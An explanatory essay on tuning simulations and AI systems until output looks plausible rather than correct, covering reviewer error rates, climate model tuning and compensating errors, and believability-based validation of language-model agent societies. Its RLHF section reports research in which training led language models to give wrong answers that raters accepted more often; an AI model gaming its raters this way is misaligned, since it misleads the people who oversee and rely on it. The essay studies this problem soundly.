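# Tuning AI systems until outputs look plausible rather than correct

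## How tuning towards plausible output can hide errors

Tuning is the adjustment of a system's parameters, prompts, settings or training signals in response to its output. For example, a climate modeller changes the number that represents the behaviour of clouds, an engineer rewrites a chatbot's instructions, or a company trains an image generator on pictures that people liked. Most simulations and AI products are tuned, and this usually makes them better, but much depends on the standard that people tune towards. Output is correct if it agrees with the facts, with measurements of the real system or with a verified answer. Such a measurement or answer is called the ground truth. Output is plausible if someone who has not checked it against the ground truth judges it realistic or right. Because correct output is usually plausible, people are tempted to tune towards plausibility instead, but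 plausible output is much less reliably correct.

Developers usually tune a system by looking at its output, changing something if the output looks wrong, and stopping when it looks right. Because they decide when to stop by appearance, errors can remain even if the developers are careful and honest and every change is a real improvement. Nobody investigates a fault that gives the expected result, and each further attempt is another chance to accept a version that is convincing but wrong.

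### Faults behind expected results

The classic example is Robert Millikan's oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge, which came out slightly too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. In *Cargo Cult Science*, Feynman (1974) said that later measurements rose gradually to the right value instead of reaching it at once. By his account, physicists who got a number well above Millikan's assumed it was a mistake, looked for a reason to discard it and found one, but they looked less hard when their number was close to his. Feynman was giving a commencement speech and offered no figures, so the story works better as an illustration than as evidence. The mechanism is still easy to believe, because every experiment has flaws, and people who look for them only after a surprising result will fix the flaws that push results away from what they expect and keep the ones that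 push towards it.

If a traffic simulation produces jams in the wrong place, the programmer goes through the code line by line. Once the simulated traffic looks realistic, the programmer stops checking, and any remaining errors can go unnoticed.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on reviving old software with AI coding agents, reports an audit that found 28 defects in the project's own automatic checks. Of these, 24 rejected good work and only 2 let bad work through. One of the two was a pass mark of 90% on a set of 13 designs. Because 12 out of 13 earned full marks, a circuit design with a proven counterexample passed. The imbalance may reflect which defects people notice, since they complain when a check rejects good work but usually don't when it passes bad work. The paper does not claim this, and the checks may simply have erred more often on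 the strict side.

For this reason, some physicists use blind analysis, in which a computer disguises the data until they have nearly finished analysing them. Stanford News (2015) reported that the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter had called for its wider use. Scientists who use it have to look for errors "whether or not they get a surprising result", Perlmutter said in PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*. It is hard to see how this would carry over to tuning by eye, which depends on looking at the result.

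### Wrong versions that pass

Suppose a developer produces 100 versions of something, 20 of them correct. A reviewer accepts 90% of the correct versions and 50% of the wrong ones. That means 18 correct versions and 40 wrong ones pass, so 69% of the accepted versions are wrong. This happens even though the reviewer is more likely to accept a correct version than a wrong one, because the developer produced four times as many wrong versions as correct ones.

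If the reviewer were stricter and passed only 10% of the wrong versions, 8 of them would get through alongside the same 18 correct ones, and the share of accepted work that is wrong would fall from 69% to 31%. Better candidates also help. If 80 of the 100 had been correct, the original lenient reviewer would have passed 72 correct versions and 10 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted work would have been wrong. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, therefore differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With a false positive rate of 50%, the accepted output can be 12% wrong or 69% wrong, depending on how many of the candidates were correct.

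More attempts do not solve this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the general rule. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the reviewer accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong one. An attempt passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). After N independent attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct accepted version is

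(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The right-hand factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the result can never exceed τp / s, the share of accepted versions that are correct. With the lenient reviewer, that limit is 0.18 / 0.58, or 31%, and five attempts are enough to nearly reach it. After five attempts, there is a 67% chance that at least one was correct and an almost 99% chance that the reviewer has accepted a version, but about two in three accepted versions are wrong.

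The figures of 90% and 50% are close to measured rates. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that they accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. An older model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the answers, so these rates may not hold for newer systems. Polling more judges helped little on MATH-500, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, but it did raise accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

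The formula treats every task as equally hard. When tasks vary in difficulty, repeated attempts become riskier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports an experiment in which language models, AI systems that generate text, wrote programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests. The researchers then ran more thorough tests on the programs that had passed. The proportion of these programs that were faulty rose with the number of attempts, although the models had not changed. Easy tasks produced a passing program within a few attempts, leaving the harder tasks, on which a faulty program was more likely to pass. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. When the researchers counted the harm of a faulty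 program as four times the benefit of a sound one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When they set the harm high enough, the best number was zero.

Tuning is probably worse than plain retrying because the developer aims each change at a reviewer's complaint. A change that removes the symptom but leaves the cause will stop the complaint just as a real repair would. Over many rounds, the remaining errors are increasingly ones this reviewer doesn't see, so the reviewer's false positive rate rises even though the reviewer is no less careful.

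### Terms from the simulation literature

People who build simulations have worried about this since the 1960s. In *Verification of Computer Simulation Models*, Naylor and Finger (1967) wanted modellers to build from clearly stated assumptions, test those assumptions against data where they could, and then compare the model's output with the real system. They called this "verification", but modellers now call it validation, as Sargent and Balci (2017) point out in *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*. Someone who tunes a model by eye skips the first two steps and makes only a loose comparison.

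In the current usage, set out in *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013), verification means making sure that a computer program correctly implements the model its builders had in mind. Validation means checking whether that model is accurate enough for its purpose. A program can pass verification even if the theory it implements is false. In calibration, modellers adjust uncertain inputs until the output matches measurements.

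Face validity means that people who know the subject judge that a model's behaviour looks reasonable. Operational validity is evidence that the output is accurate enough for the stated purpose over the whole range of intended conditions. Modellers can gather such evidence with held-out data, which is real data that they keep out of the tuning and use only for the final test. Feynman similarly said that a finished theory should get something right besides the facts that suggested it.

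Sargent also distinguishes the model builder's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a valid model, from the model user's risk, which is the chance of accepting an invalid one. For the lenient reviewer above, these are 10% and 50%. Sargent advises keeping the user's risk small, but the tuning loop tends to increase it. Each rejection immediately gives the builder more work, while the consequences of a wrong acceptance come later and often fall on someone else.

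### Why a good match cannot prove a model true

Held-out data are a far better test than appearance, but a match with measurements does not prove that a model is true. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, criticised modellers who called their groundwater and geochemical models "verified", some of them in work on the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. A true model's output will match the observations, but concluding from a match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may also stay at home in fine weather, so finding that person at home does not prove that it is raining. A match therefore does not rule out other models that would also have matched, although a mismatch does show that something is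 wrong, either in the main hypothesis or in one of the many assumptions that a model needs in order to run.

Such rival models are easy to construct. For example, in an aquifer that rain replenishes and that drains into a river at a fixed level, the steady water levels in wells depend on the ratio between the rate at which rain soaks in and the ease with which water moves through the ground. If both double, the well levels stay the same, but the water moves twice as fast and a pollutant reaches the river in half the time. A modeller who tunes only to well levels cannot tell the two aquifers apart, even though the difference in speed is what matters to anyone siting a waste dump.

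Social simulations have the same problem. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, note that several individual-level mechanisms can explain the same large-scale pattern. In Thomas Schelling's model, segregated neighbourhoods emerge from the preferences of individual households. Discriminatory lending and structural racism also produce them, and call for different remedies.

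Compensating errors are a special case, in which two or more mistakes cancel in the quantity that people check. They are a current concern for climate models that modellers have adjusted to observed temperatures. Oreskes and colleagues stress that there is often no way to know that errors have cancelled.

Oreskes and colleagues also describe how hydrologists ended up tuning their models to held-out data. They would split their measurements, calibrate a model on one part and "verify" it on the other. The model usually fitted the second part poorly, so they tuned it further until it fitted, which made the supposed test a second round of calibration. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions researchers later checked against events. None had predicted accurately. Five is a small sample, and such predictions can fail because of unforeseen changes as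 well as a faulty picture of the system. But good fits to past data had given little protection against wrong predictions.

Not all modellers accept the argument. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and others thought models could only be invalidated. They disagree partly because they define validation differently. Sargent asks that a model be accurate enough for a stated purpose, which evidence can support without proving the model true. Oreskes and colleagues themselves say that the logical point applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it gives no special reason to distrust tuned models. Tuned models deserve particular distrust because they match observations partly as a result of their builders adjusting them to do so. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model by degrees,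 and more strongly as they grow in number and variety. Observations that were used to tune the model add little confirmation.

### Approval as a training signal

In AI assistants, much of the tuning loop runs automatically, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, in which people first rate a sample of a language model's outputs, often by picking the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model over many rounds so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. They use predicted ratings because having people judge every output would cost too much, and they use the raters' judgments as a substitute for the truth because experts with unlimited time, who would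 judge better, are too expensive for large-scale training. Each substitution introduces errors. Raters in a hurry miss subtle mistakes and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering, and the reward model learns to do the same. A wrong answer can then score highly because it looks right. In their experiment, Wen and colleagues found that raters accepted more of the wrong answers after such training than before it.

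### What plausibility checks are good for

Looking at the output is still a sensible place to start because it is much cheaper than thorough validation. Sargent observes that the cost of validation climbs ever faster as modellers seek more confidence, while each further gain in confidence is worth less to the user. Looking at the output also catches gross faults that anyone who knows the business can spot quickly. For example, a simulated factory with no parts in process should usually produce no goods, and a queue should keep growing if customers arrive faster than the clerk can serve them.

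Rejections are also more reliable than acceptances. The lenient reviewer in the example rejected 42 versions, and 40 of them (95%) were wrong. The accepted versions were still correct more often than the original set, at 31% compared with 20%.

Comparison by eye is a stronger check when there are real data to compare against. Sargent and Balci recall a doctoral project from the early 1970s in which Harold Anderson simulated an interactive computer at IBM. Standard statistical tests were not possible, so Anderson compared graphs of the simulated and real behaviour. The work revealed a programming error in the real machine's operating system.

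Sometimes modellers cannot check a model against the real system, as with a waste store ten thousand years from now or a factory that has not been built. Sargent says that in these cases they mainly have to explore how the model behaves, ask experts whether that behaviour is reasonable and compare the results with other models, and that they usually cannot reach very high confidence. Oreskes and colleagues would still use such models to ask "what if" questions and to find out which quantities most need measuring. They are warier of using a model to confirm a result decided beforehand.

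## Climate models adjusted to match observed temperatures

Scientists use climate models, which are computer programs that simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, to explain past climate and project future warming. These models are probably the best-documented case of tuning a simulation, because several teams have published what they adjusted and why. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey of 23 modelling centres, 22 of which reported adjusting parameters to give their models desired properties.

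Climate modellers have become open about tuning only fairly recently. According to Hourdin and colleagues, the organisers of CMIP5, an international comparison of climate models, did not require modellers to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suspect that many modellers saw tuning as tinkering that did not belong in a scientific paper, and that some worried about helping people who reject climate projections.

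### Why the models need adjustable numbers

A global model divides the atmosphere into cells, typically 25 to 300 km across, and solves the equations of fluid motion on that grid. Many clouds are only about a kilometre wide, too small for the grid to represent. But clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, so modellers cannot leave them out. They therefore write a simplified rule, called a parameterisation, which uses the average conditions in a cell to estimate how much of it is cloudy and when the clouds rain.

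These rules contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as the average speed at which ice crystals fall through a cell. Real crystals vary in size and fall at different speeds, so a modeller can find a reasonable range for this number but no single true value.

On balance, clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but that figure is uncertain by several watts. Hourdin and colleagues report that changing a model's energy balance by 1 watt per square metre typically shifts its global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Even a model with carefully designed clouds can therefore settle at a temperature that is a few degrees wrong.

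### One round of tuning

The usual target is the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses. Sunlight delivers about 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. The Earth absorbs about 240 and sends almost the same amount back to space as heat. The difference, about half a watt, mostly warms the oceans. In the survey, 70% of centres rated this balance a decisive target.

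Modellers then pick an uncertain parameter that strongly affects the energy balance, such as the fall speed of ice crystals. They run the atmospheric part of the model for several simulated years, using observed sea temperatures, and compare the result with satellite data. If the crystals fall faster, the model has less ice cloud, so it absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat. The modellers look for a value at which the absorbed sunlight and the lost heat nearly balance, with both close to 240 watts per square metre. They then connect the atmosphere to a simulated ocean and check that the temperature stays realistic. If it doesn't, they repeat the process.

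This is a better check than judging whether the output looks reasonable, because the target comes from measurements, although scientists also adjust the satellite data to satisfy the expected balance. But a correct global total is little evidence that the model represents clouds correctly. In a 2012 paper on tuning the Hamburg climate model, quoted in Science of Doom's *Models On and Off the Catwalk Part Four* (2014), Mauritsen and colleagues wrote that tuning adjusts "a deficient representation of clouds, without necessarily aiming at improving the latter".

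### Three versions of one model

Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013), in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, showed that a model with a correct energy balance can still be substantially wrong in other ways. They worked with CM3, a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), a US government laboratory in Princeton. One of its parameters is the average radius cloud droplets must reach before the cloud starts to rain. A larger threshold delays the rain and makes the simulated world cloudier.

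The researchers built two alternatives to the standard model, one with a lower threshold and the other with a higher threshold, and adjusted other uncertain cloud parameters to restore the energy balance. They then simulated the years 1860 to 2005 five times with each version. The thresholds in the table come from Science of Doom's *Models On and Off the Catwalk Part Five* (2017), a blog post that quotes the paper at length.

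| Version | Droplet threshold (micrometres) | Simulated twentieth-century warming |
|---|---|---|
| CM3w | 6.0 | 0.57 °C |
| CM3 (standard) | 8.2 | 0.22 °C |
| CM3c | 10.6 | essentially none |
| Observations | | 0.53–0.59 °C |

The three versions simulated nearly indistinguishable climates for 1981 to 2000, so comparing them only with the present day would have given almost no reason to prefer one to another.

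The three versions differed in their response to aerosols, the fine particles that people release by burning fuel and in other ways. Cloud droplets form on these particles, so polluted clouds have more and smaller droplets. Such clouds are brighter and take longer to rain, which cools the planet and offsets part of the greenhouse warming. The water a cloud can hold before it rains is roughly the number of droplets times the volume of a droplet at the threshold size for rain. A droplet with a radius of 10.6 micrometres has 5.5 times the volume of one with a radius of 6.0, so with the higher threshold, each droplet that pollution adds lets the cloud hold 5.5 times as much extra water. The cooling from aerosols acting on clouds differed by as much as 1.2 watts per square metre between versions.

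Satellite observations of rain formation support the higher threshold. CM3w matches the temperature record but uses a threshold that is too low, while CM3c uses a more realistic threshold but simulates twentieth-century temperatures very unrealistically. Golaz and colleagues concluded that this might indicate compensating errors. If the realistic threshold gives the wrong warming, something else in the model is probably wrong, and the low threshold compensates for it. They could not identify the other error.

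The comparison is strong evidence because the three versions share nearly all their code. In a conference abstract, *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*, the same researchers noted that all the chosen cloud parameter values lay within the range of other GFDL models, and called the simulated warming "to a large degree, tunable". They had tested only one model but did not think it was unusual.

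GFDL had not explicitly tuned CM3 to the temperature record, and it submitted the standard version to CMIP5 even though that version warmed by less than half the observed amount. The researchers built the other two versions only after the laboratory had frozen the model. A team judging by the temperature curve alone would have chosen CM3w and had little reason to check how it simulated raindrops.

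### How two errors cancel in the past and not in the future

An approximate formula in Hourdin and colleagues shows why errors in aerosols are so easy to hide. When the forces that heat the planet grow gradually, the warming is

ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

Here F is the forcing, the net extra energy from greenhouse gases, aerosols and other causes. κ is the heat the deep ocean takes up for each degree of warming. λ is negative, and −λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. A model with a small −λ has a high climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide.

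Suppose greenhouse gases add 2.5 watts per square metre. In one model, aerosols take away 0.5 watts and κ − λ is 2.0, so the warming (net forcing divided by κ − λ) is 2.0 / 2.0, or 1 °C. In a second model, aerosols take away 1.3 watts and κ − λ is 1.2, so the warming is 1.2 / 1.2, also 1 °C. Both models match past warming. Now suppose greenhouse forcing doubles to 5.0 watts while the aerosols stay the same, which is a fair assumption if governments keep cleaning up the air. The first model then gives about 2.3 °C of warming and the second about 3.1 °C.

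There are signs that climate models match observed warming partly because differences in their sensitivity and forcing offset each other. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that models with a high sensitivity tended to have a weaker total forcing, so simulated past warming varied less across models than it otherwise would have. A later study of the CMIP5 models found a less clear pattern. Such a pattern can appear without any cheating. Mauritsen and colleagues wrote in 2012, as quoted by Science of Doom, that a model unable to reproduce the twentieth century "would probably not see publication". If teams keep revising models until they match the temperature record, the resulting models will reproduce the observed warming with different combinations of sensitivity and forcing.

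Such compensation can sometimes be detected, though. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, used a very simple climate model to test a sensitivity of 7 °C paired with aerosol cooling strong enough to offset it. The total warming came out about right, but the simulated world was colder than the real one from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off, while greenhouse warming kept growing, so the two could not cancel throughout. Checking the whole temperature curve, and not only its end point, can therefore reveal errors that cancel out in the total.

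### Lowering a model's sensitivity on purpose

Mauritsen and Roeckner also describe a team that openly tuned its climate model to match the temperature record. In 2013 the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg finished correcting several programming errors in the atmospheric part of its model. The corrected version had a sensitivity of about 7 °C, twice that of its predecessor, because its low tropical clouds dissipated quickly as the climate warmed and let in more sunlight. The predecessor had already simulated more warming than was observed, and Mauritsen and Roeckner estimate that a model with the new sensitivity would have overshot the observed warming by about half a degree.

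The team did not want to put the programming errors back, and at the time it had no plans to add aerosol effects that could have offset the warming. It decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 °C.

Measuring a model's sensitivity properly can take months, because the simulated ocean first has to settle. As a shortcut, the team ran the atmosphere alone for ten simulated years with observed sea temperatures, ran it again with the sea 4 °C warmer, and calculated how much more heat the planet lost per degree of warming. If a new version lost half as much extra heat as the old one, it was about twice as sensitive. Both runs fitted into one night, so the team could track sensitivity while changing the model.

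The most effective parameter was the rate at which small convective clouds mix with the surrounding air. Raising it largely removed the excess sensitivity, but after other changes the estimated sensitivity rose again to nearly 5 °C. The team corrected that, but then the sea ice was too thin and too little rain fell on tropical land. After more compromises, the team reached a sensitivity of 2.8 °C. The average of 100 simulations then followed the observed long-term warming very closely.

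The match with observed temperatures shows only that the tuning worked, and Mauritsen and Roeckner call a reasonable match a "necessary, but insufficient" test of a model's projections. They acknowledge that the target sensitivity of 3 °C reflected the team's experience in 2014 rather than a detailed calculation. The team also set no separate limits on the individual cloud processes that make up the sensitivity, so some of these may be wrong even if the total is right.

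They add that the institute had used the temperature record to guide its model development before, though less explicitly. For years it saw little reason to include the effects of aerosols on clouds, because the simulated warming looked reasonable without them. This resembles Feynman's story about the electron's charge, and it makes tuning hard to separate from ordinary model development.

### Wrong sunlight balanced by wrong clouds

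Researchers studying the GFDL model could only infer that errors were cancelling. In *Investigating cloud–radiation error compensations stemming from climate model calibration*, Coulon-Decorzens, Hourdin and Villefranque put a known error into a model and observed the effect of tuning.

The error was in the radiation code, the part of a model that calculates how light passes through the air. Most radiation codes ignore light that enters or leaves through the sides of clouds. When the sun is low, real clouds reflect extra light from their sides, so these codes make clouds too dim by around 10 watts per square metre. When the sun is overhead, light escapes through the sides of real clouds, so the codes make clouds too bright by a similar amount.

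The researchers simulated small cumulus clouds with cells 25 metres wide and traced light through them in three dimensions to serve as ground truth. They then tuned 13 cloud parameters in a single column of a French climate model so that the reflected sunlight matched this reference with the sun at three different heights. They did this once with a radiation code that includes the sides of clouds and once with the simpler code.

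With the simpler code, tuning produced too much cloud. In the reference scenes, clouds filled 3% to 11% of the cloudiest layer of air. The best version with the simpler code missed this peak by 9.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for the more complete code. The extra cloud made up for only part of the brightness missing when the sun was low, because it also made the clouds too bright when the sun was overhead. The reflected sunlight was still wrong by about 8 watts on average.

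Part of the gap came from other settings in the radiation code that suited the more complete version better. With fairer settings, the cloud errors were 8.4 and 4.4 points. The researchers also tried tuning to the average over eight heights of the sun, where the errors for low and high sun mostly cancel. Both codes then gave similar amounts of cloud. Average sunlight was right to within about a watt, but the simpler code's error at low sun grew because the tuning target no longer penalised it.

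This is good evidence that tuning can shift an error from one part of a model to another. It does not establish how large the effect is in a full climate model, which has many more processes that could absorb the error, and Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues warn against applying their figures to such models.

### Whether tuning improves projections

Cancelling errors also make models harder to improve. If a team fixes only one of two errors that cancel each other, the output gets worse and the fix looks like a mistake. Hourdin and colleagues say that weather forecasters have known about this problem for decades, and that heavy tuning can keep good new ideas out of a model.

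In *A Caveat Note on Tuning in the Development of Coupled Climate Models*, Dommenget and Rezny (2018) asked whether tuning improves projections. They varied the physical parameters of GREB, a much simplified climate model that needs little enough computing to be run many times. They found that tuning can improve the match with past climate, but that it neither brings the model closer to the true physics nor significantly improves projections of future change. Flux correction, a cruder method in which modellers directly add or remove heat or water to keep a model near the observed climate, did well in most respects. It leaves the model's errors visible and does not make different parts of the model depend on each other's errors.

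Dommenget and Rezny call this a pilot study, and it is hard to know how far it applies to models vastly more complex than GREB. An earlier abstract of the work, *The development of coupled climate models*, described tuning full-scale models as "very likely to fail". The published paper reports limited skill on average, which seems closer to what an experiment with such a simple model can support.

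None of this refutes human-caused warming. Thermometers recorded the warming, and in the nineteenth century, before there were climate models to tune, physicists measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. The greenhouse forcing is fairly well known, and most of the uncertainty in the total forcing comes from aerosols. CM3c shows almost no warming because its cooling from human-made aerosols is too strong. Tuning can change how much warming a model projects, but there is no sign that it creates the warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner tried to lower their model's climate sensitivity but never got it much below 3 °C.

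### How modellers defend tuning

Most modellers would say they have to make such adjustments. A realistic temperature requires an energy balance accurate to a few tenths of a watt. To save computing time, many models do not recalculate radiation at every time step, and Hourdin and colleagues note that this alone can introduce errors of several watts. No foreseeable improvement in how models represent clouds will remove the need for a final adjustment. Hourdin and colleagues call some compensation of errors desirable for now, because a model with the wrong energy balance would get most other things wrong too. They ask only that the final parameter values remain acceptable to people who study the processes. CM3w's threshold of 6.0 micrometres would not meet that standard.

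Modellers disagree about whether models should be tuned to the temperature record. In the survey, 35% of centres rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive during development, and 30% said they would not consider it at all. Either policy is defensible if the team declares it. As with any held-out data, a match with the record is evidence of skill only if the centre did not tune to it. Anyone pooling results from many models therefore needs to know which ones were tuned to the record. Even teams that sincerely try not to tune to it find this hard, because every modeller already knows what the curve looks like.

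Hourdin and colleagues recommended that each centre publish its tuning targets, say whether it used the temperature record, and list every parameter it had to push to its limits. They also suggested publishing two or more versions of a model that differ only in their tuning, as Golaz and colleagues had done. Researchers could build versions with a very high or very low climate sensitivity that still match the twentieth century, then test them on climates that nobody had tuned to, such as the last ice age. A version that failed this test would help narrow the range of possible sensitivities.

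### Keeping every version that the data allow

Some teams have stopped looking for a single best version. In history matching, modellers try to rule out bad parameter values and keep everything else. They start with a plausible range for each parameter and run the model with a spread of combinations, typically about ten for each parameter. These runs train an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts what the climate model would produce for any other combination and how uncertain that prediction is. For each combination and each target, they then calculate

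I = |r − μ| / √(σ² + T²)

where r is the target value, μ is the emulator's prediction, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction and T is the error that the modellers are willing to tolerate. They discard a combination if I exceeds a cutoff, usually between 2 and 3, for any of the targets. They then run the climate model again with some of the surviving combinations, train a better emulator and repeat.

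For example, suppose the target is 240 watts, the tolerance is 4 and the cutoff is 3. If the emulator predicts 254 watts with an uncertainty of 3, then I is 14 / 5, or 2.8, and the modellers keep the combination. If further runs confirm the 254 watts and reduce the uncertainty to 0.5, I rises to about 3.5 and they discard it. The modellers therefore keep a combination while error in the emulator could still explain the mismatch.

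With this method, modellers don't have to treat one set of values as correct. All three versions of CM3 could pass a test against the present-day energy balance, and everyone could then see how much their warming differs. The method is also easier to reproduce than tuning by hand, which is one reason *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model with machine-learning-based emulators and history matching* applies it to the atmospheric part of another global model.

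However, people still choose the targets and tolerances, and a version with cancelling errors will survive if no target tests either error separately. Some French modellers reduce this risk by first comparing the clouds their model produces in a single column of air with detailed cloud simulations. They rule out parameter values that give a poor match, then tune the global model with the values that remain.

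History matching can also rule out every combination of settings. Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues gave the simpler radiation code correct clouds and tested whether its settings could be tuned to match the true sunlight. No combination came within the original tolerance of 3.5 watts. They had to raise the tolerance to 9 watts before any passed, which meant that the fault lay in the code itself and tuning could not repair it.

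## Simulated societies judged by whether the agents seem human

Researchers who simulate societies often have no data comparable to the satellite measurements that climate modellers can tune to, so many ask people whether the simulated characters seem human.

Simulated societies are usually agent-based models. The modeller creates many agents, which stand for people, households or firms, gives each one rules of behaviour and lets them interact. In Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, the only rule is that a household moves when too few of its neighbours belong to its own group.

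Social scientists have long complained that the rules in these models are too simple to describe people, and that modellers often choose rules because they sound sensible, without checking them against data. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models seem to solve the first problem but may make the second worse.

In the newer "generative" models, a language model decides what each agent does. The modeller gives every agent a persona, a short description of who it is. The program stores what happens to the agent as a memory, prompts the language model to plan the agent's day, and prompts it again whenever the agent has to react or reply to someone. Words such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand here for text the language model generates.

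### A town of 25 agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, Smallville, a small town in a computer game with 25 agents run by ChatGPT. Each agent started with a one-paragraph description. The program recorded the agent's experiences as plain sentences and, when the agent had to act, selected the most recent, important and relevant memories. It also asked the model to draw general conclusions from those memories, which the researchers called reflections. Without reflections, an agent named Maria didn't know what to give her friend Wolfgang for his birthday, despite many conversations with him, but with them she suggested books on composing music mathematically.

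To test the agents, Park and colleagues interviewed them after two simulated days, asking 25 questions such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" They then recruited 100 people online, and each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its memories. For each of five interview questions, each rater ranked five answers from most to least believable. Four answers came from versions of the program with more or less of its memory system switched on. The fifth came from a paid online worker who had watched the same replay and answered in character.

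The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live uses to rate players. Two versions with equal scores would each win about half of their comparisons with each other.

| Source of the answers | Believability score |
|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Online workers | 22.95 |
| Without any stored memories | 21.21 |

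The differences were statistically significant, except the one between the workers and the program without memories.

This is good evidence that memory, planning and reflection make agents more believable, which is what Park and colleagues wanted to know, but not that the agents behave as real people would. Smallville's residents are fictional, so there was no correct answer to what Maria would buy. Raters could check an answer against the agent's memories, but otherwise they could only compare it with their own idea of how such a person talks.

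The ranking is a reason for caution, because answers written by people came fourth out of five. They should have come first if believability measured closeness to what people say. The workers were playing a role, perhaps without much effort, and Park and colleagues say they wanted a basic standard of competence, not the best people can do. But the same thing happens in conversation. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, cite a version of the Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would score about 50%, so the model was better than people at seeming human.

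Believable individuals also don't guarantee a realistic town. Park and colleagues told one agent, Isabella, that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 she had invited turned up. The researchers searched the agents' memories to make sure none had invented the news. But they had no real town to compare with, so nobody can tell whether news spreads through Smallville at a realistic speed.

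### How researchers check these models

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language-model agents to simulate human social behaviour. In 22 of them, the main validation was subjective judgement, and 15 of those used no other kind of validation. The judges were experts (often the researchers themselves), online workers or language models. In the worst cases, a language model rated the plausibility of its own output. About half of the 35 studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence.

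Only one person classified the studies, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. The search also ended in March 2025, but later work supports the same conclusion. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulations from 350 papers published up to May 2026. Of the simulations it could classify, only 36.1% used data from real societies as their reference. The others relied on idealised theories or on nothing outside the simulation.

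Larooij and Törnberg also found that calibration had mostly been reduced to rewriting prompts, generally to improve face validity. In an ordinary agent-based model, a modeller might adjust the chance that an agent passes on a rumour until the rumour spreads at the measured speed. A language model has no such number to adjust. *Too Human to Model* (2025), which describes building one of these simulations, likewise reports that if the curve rises too fast, there is no obvious parameter to change. A modeller can, however, easily edit the instructions until the agents sound right.

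Tuning agents until they seem human fixes the errors that people notice. Some Smallville agents walked into an occupied bathroom in the college dormitory because they assumed it had room for several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do. Park and colleagues suggest describing it as a "one-person bathroom", which would probably work. But nobody will write a correction for an agent that shares news slightly too readily, because this looks normal in any single conversation.

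A prompt can also contain the result the simulation is supposed to produce. One study of fake news told its agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs, then reported that they did so. When *The PIMMUR Principles* removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%. The paper also asked six language models to look for unnecessary steering in the instructions of the audited simulations, and the models flagged 50.6% of them. That figure is unreliable, since one model flagged 27% and another 72%, and the models often objected to harmless personality descriptions. The fake-news experiment is better evidence because it changed one instruction and measured the effect.

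Many studies also report a single run, although the same prompt can produce different output each time. Cost is probably one reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simple simulation with 100 agents cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Testing every combination of ten values for two settings, ten times each, would have cost $5,000, and 20 times as much with a better model.

### Agents that are too polite

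Smallville's agents were oddly formal. Mei would greet her husband, John, ask politely about his day and tell him it had been good talking to him. Other agents offered Isabella ideas for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These didn't suit her character, but she rarely refused, and she later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that training chatbots to follow instructions had caused this behavior.

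Larooij and Törnberg report the same tendency in studies that compared agents with people, where the agents wrote longer, more articulate and more respectful messages. Readers often miss such differences, but text-analysis software can usually find them.

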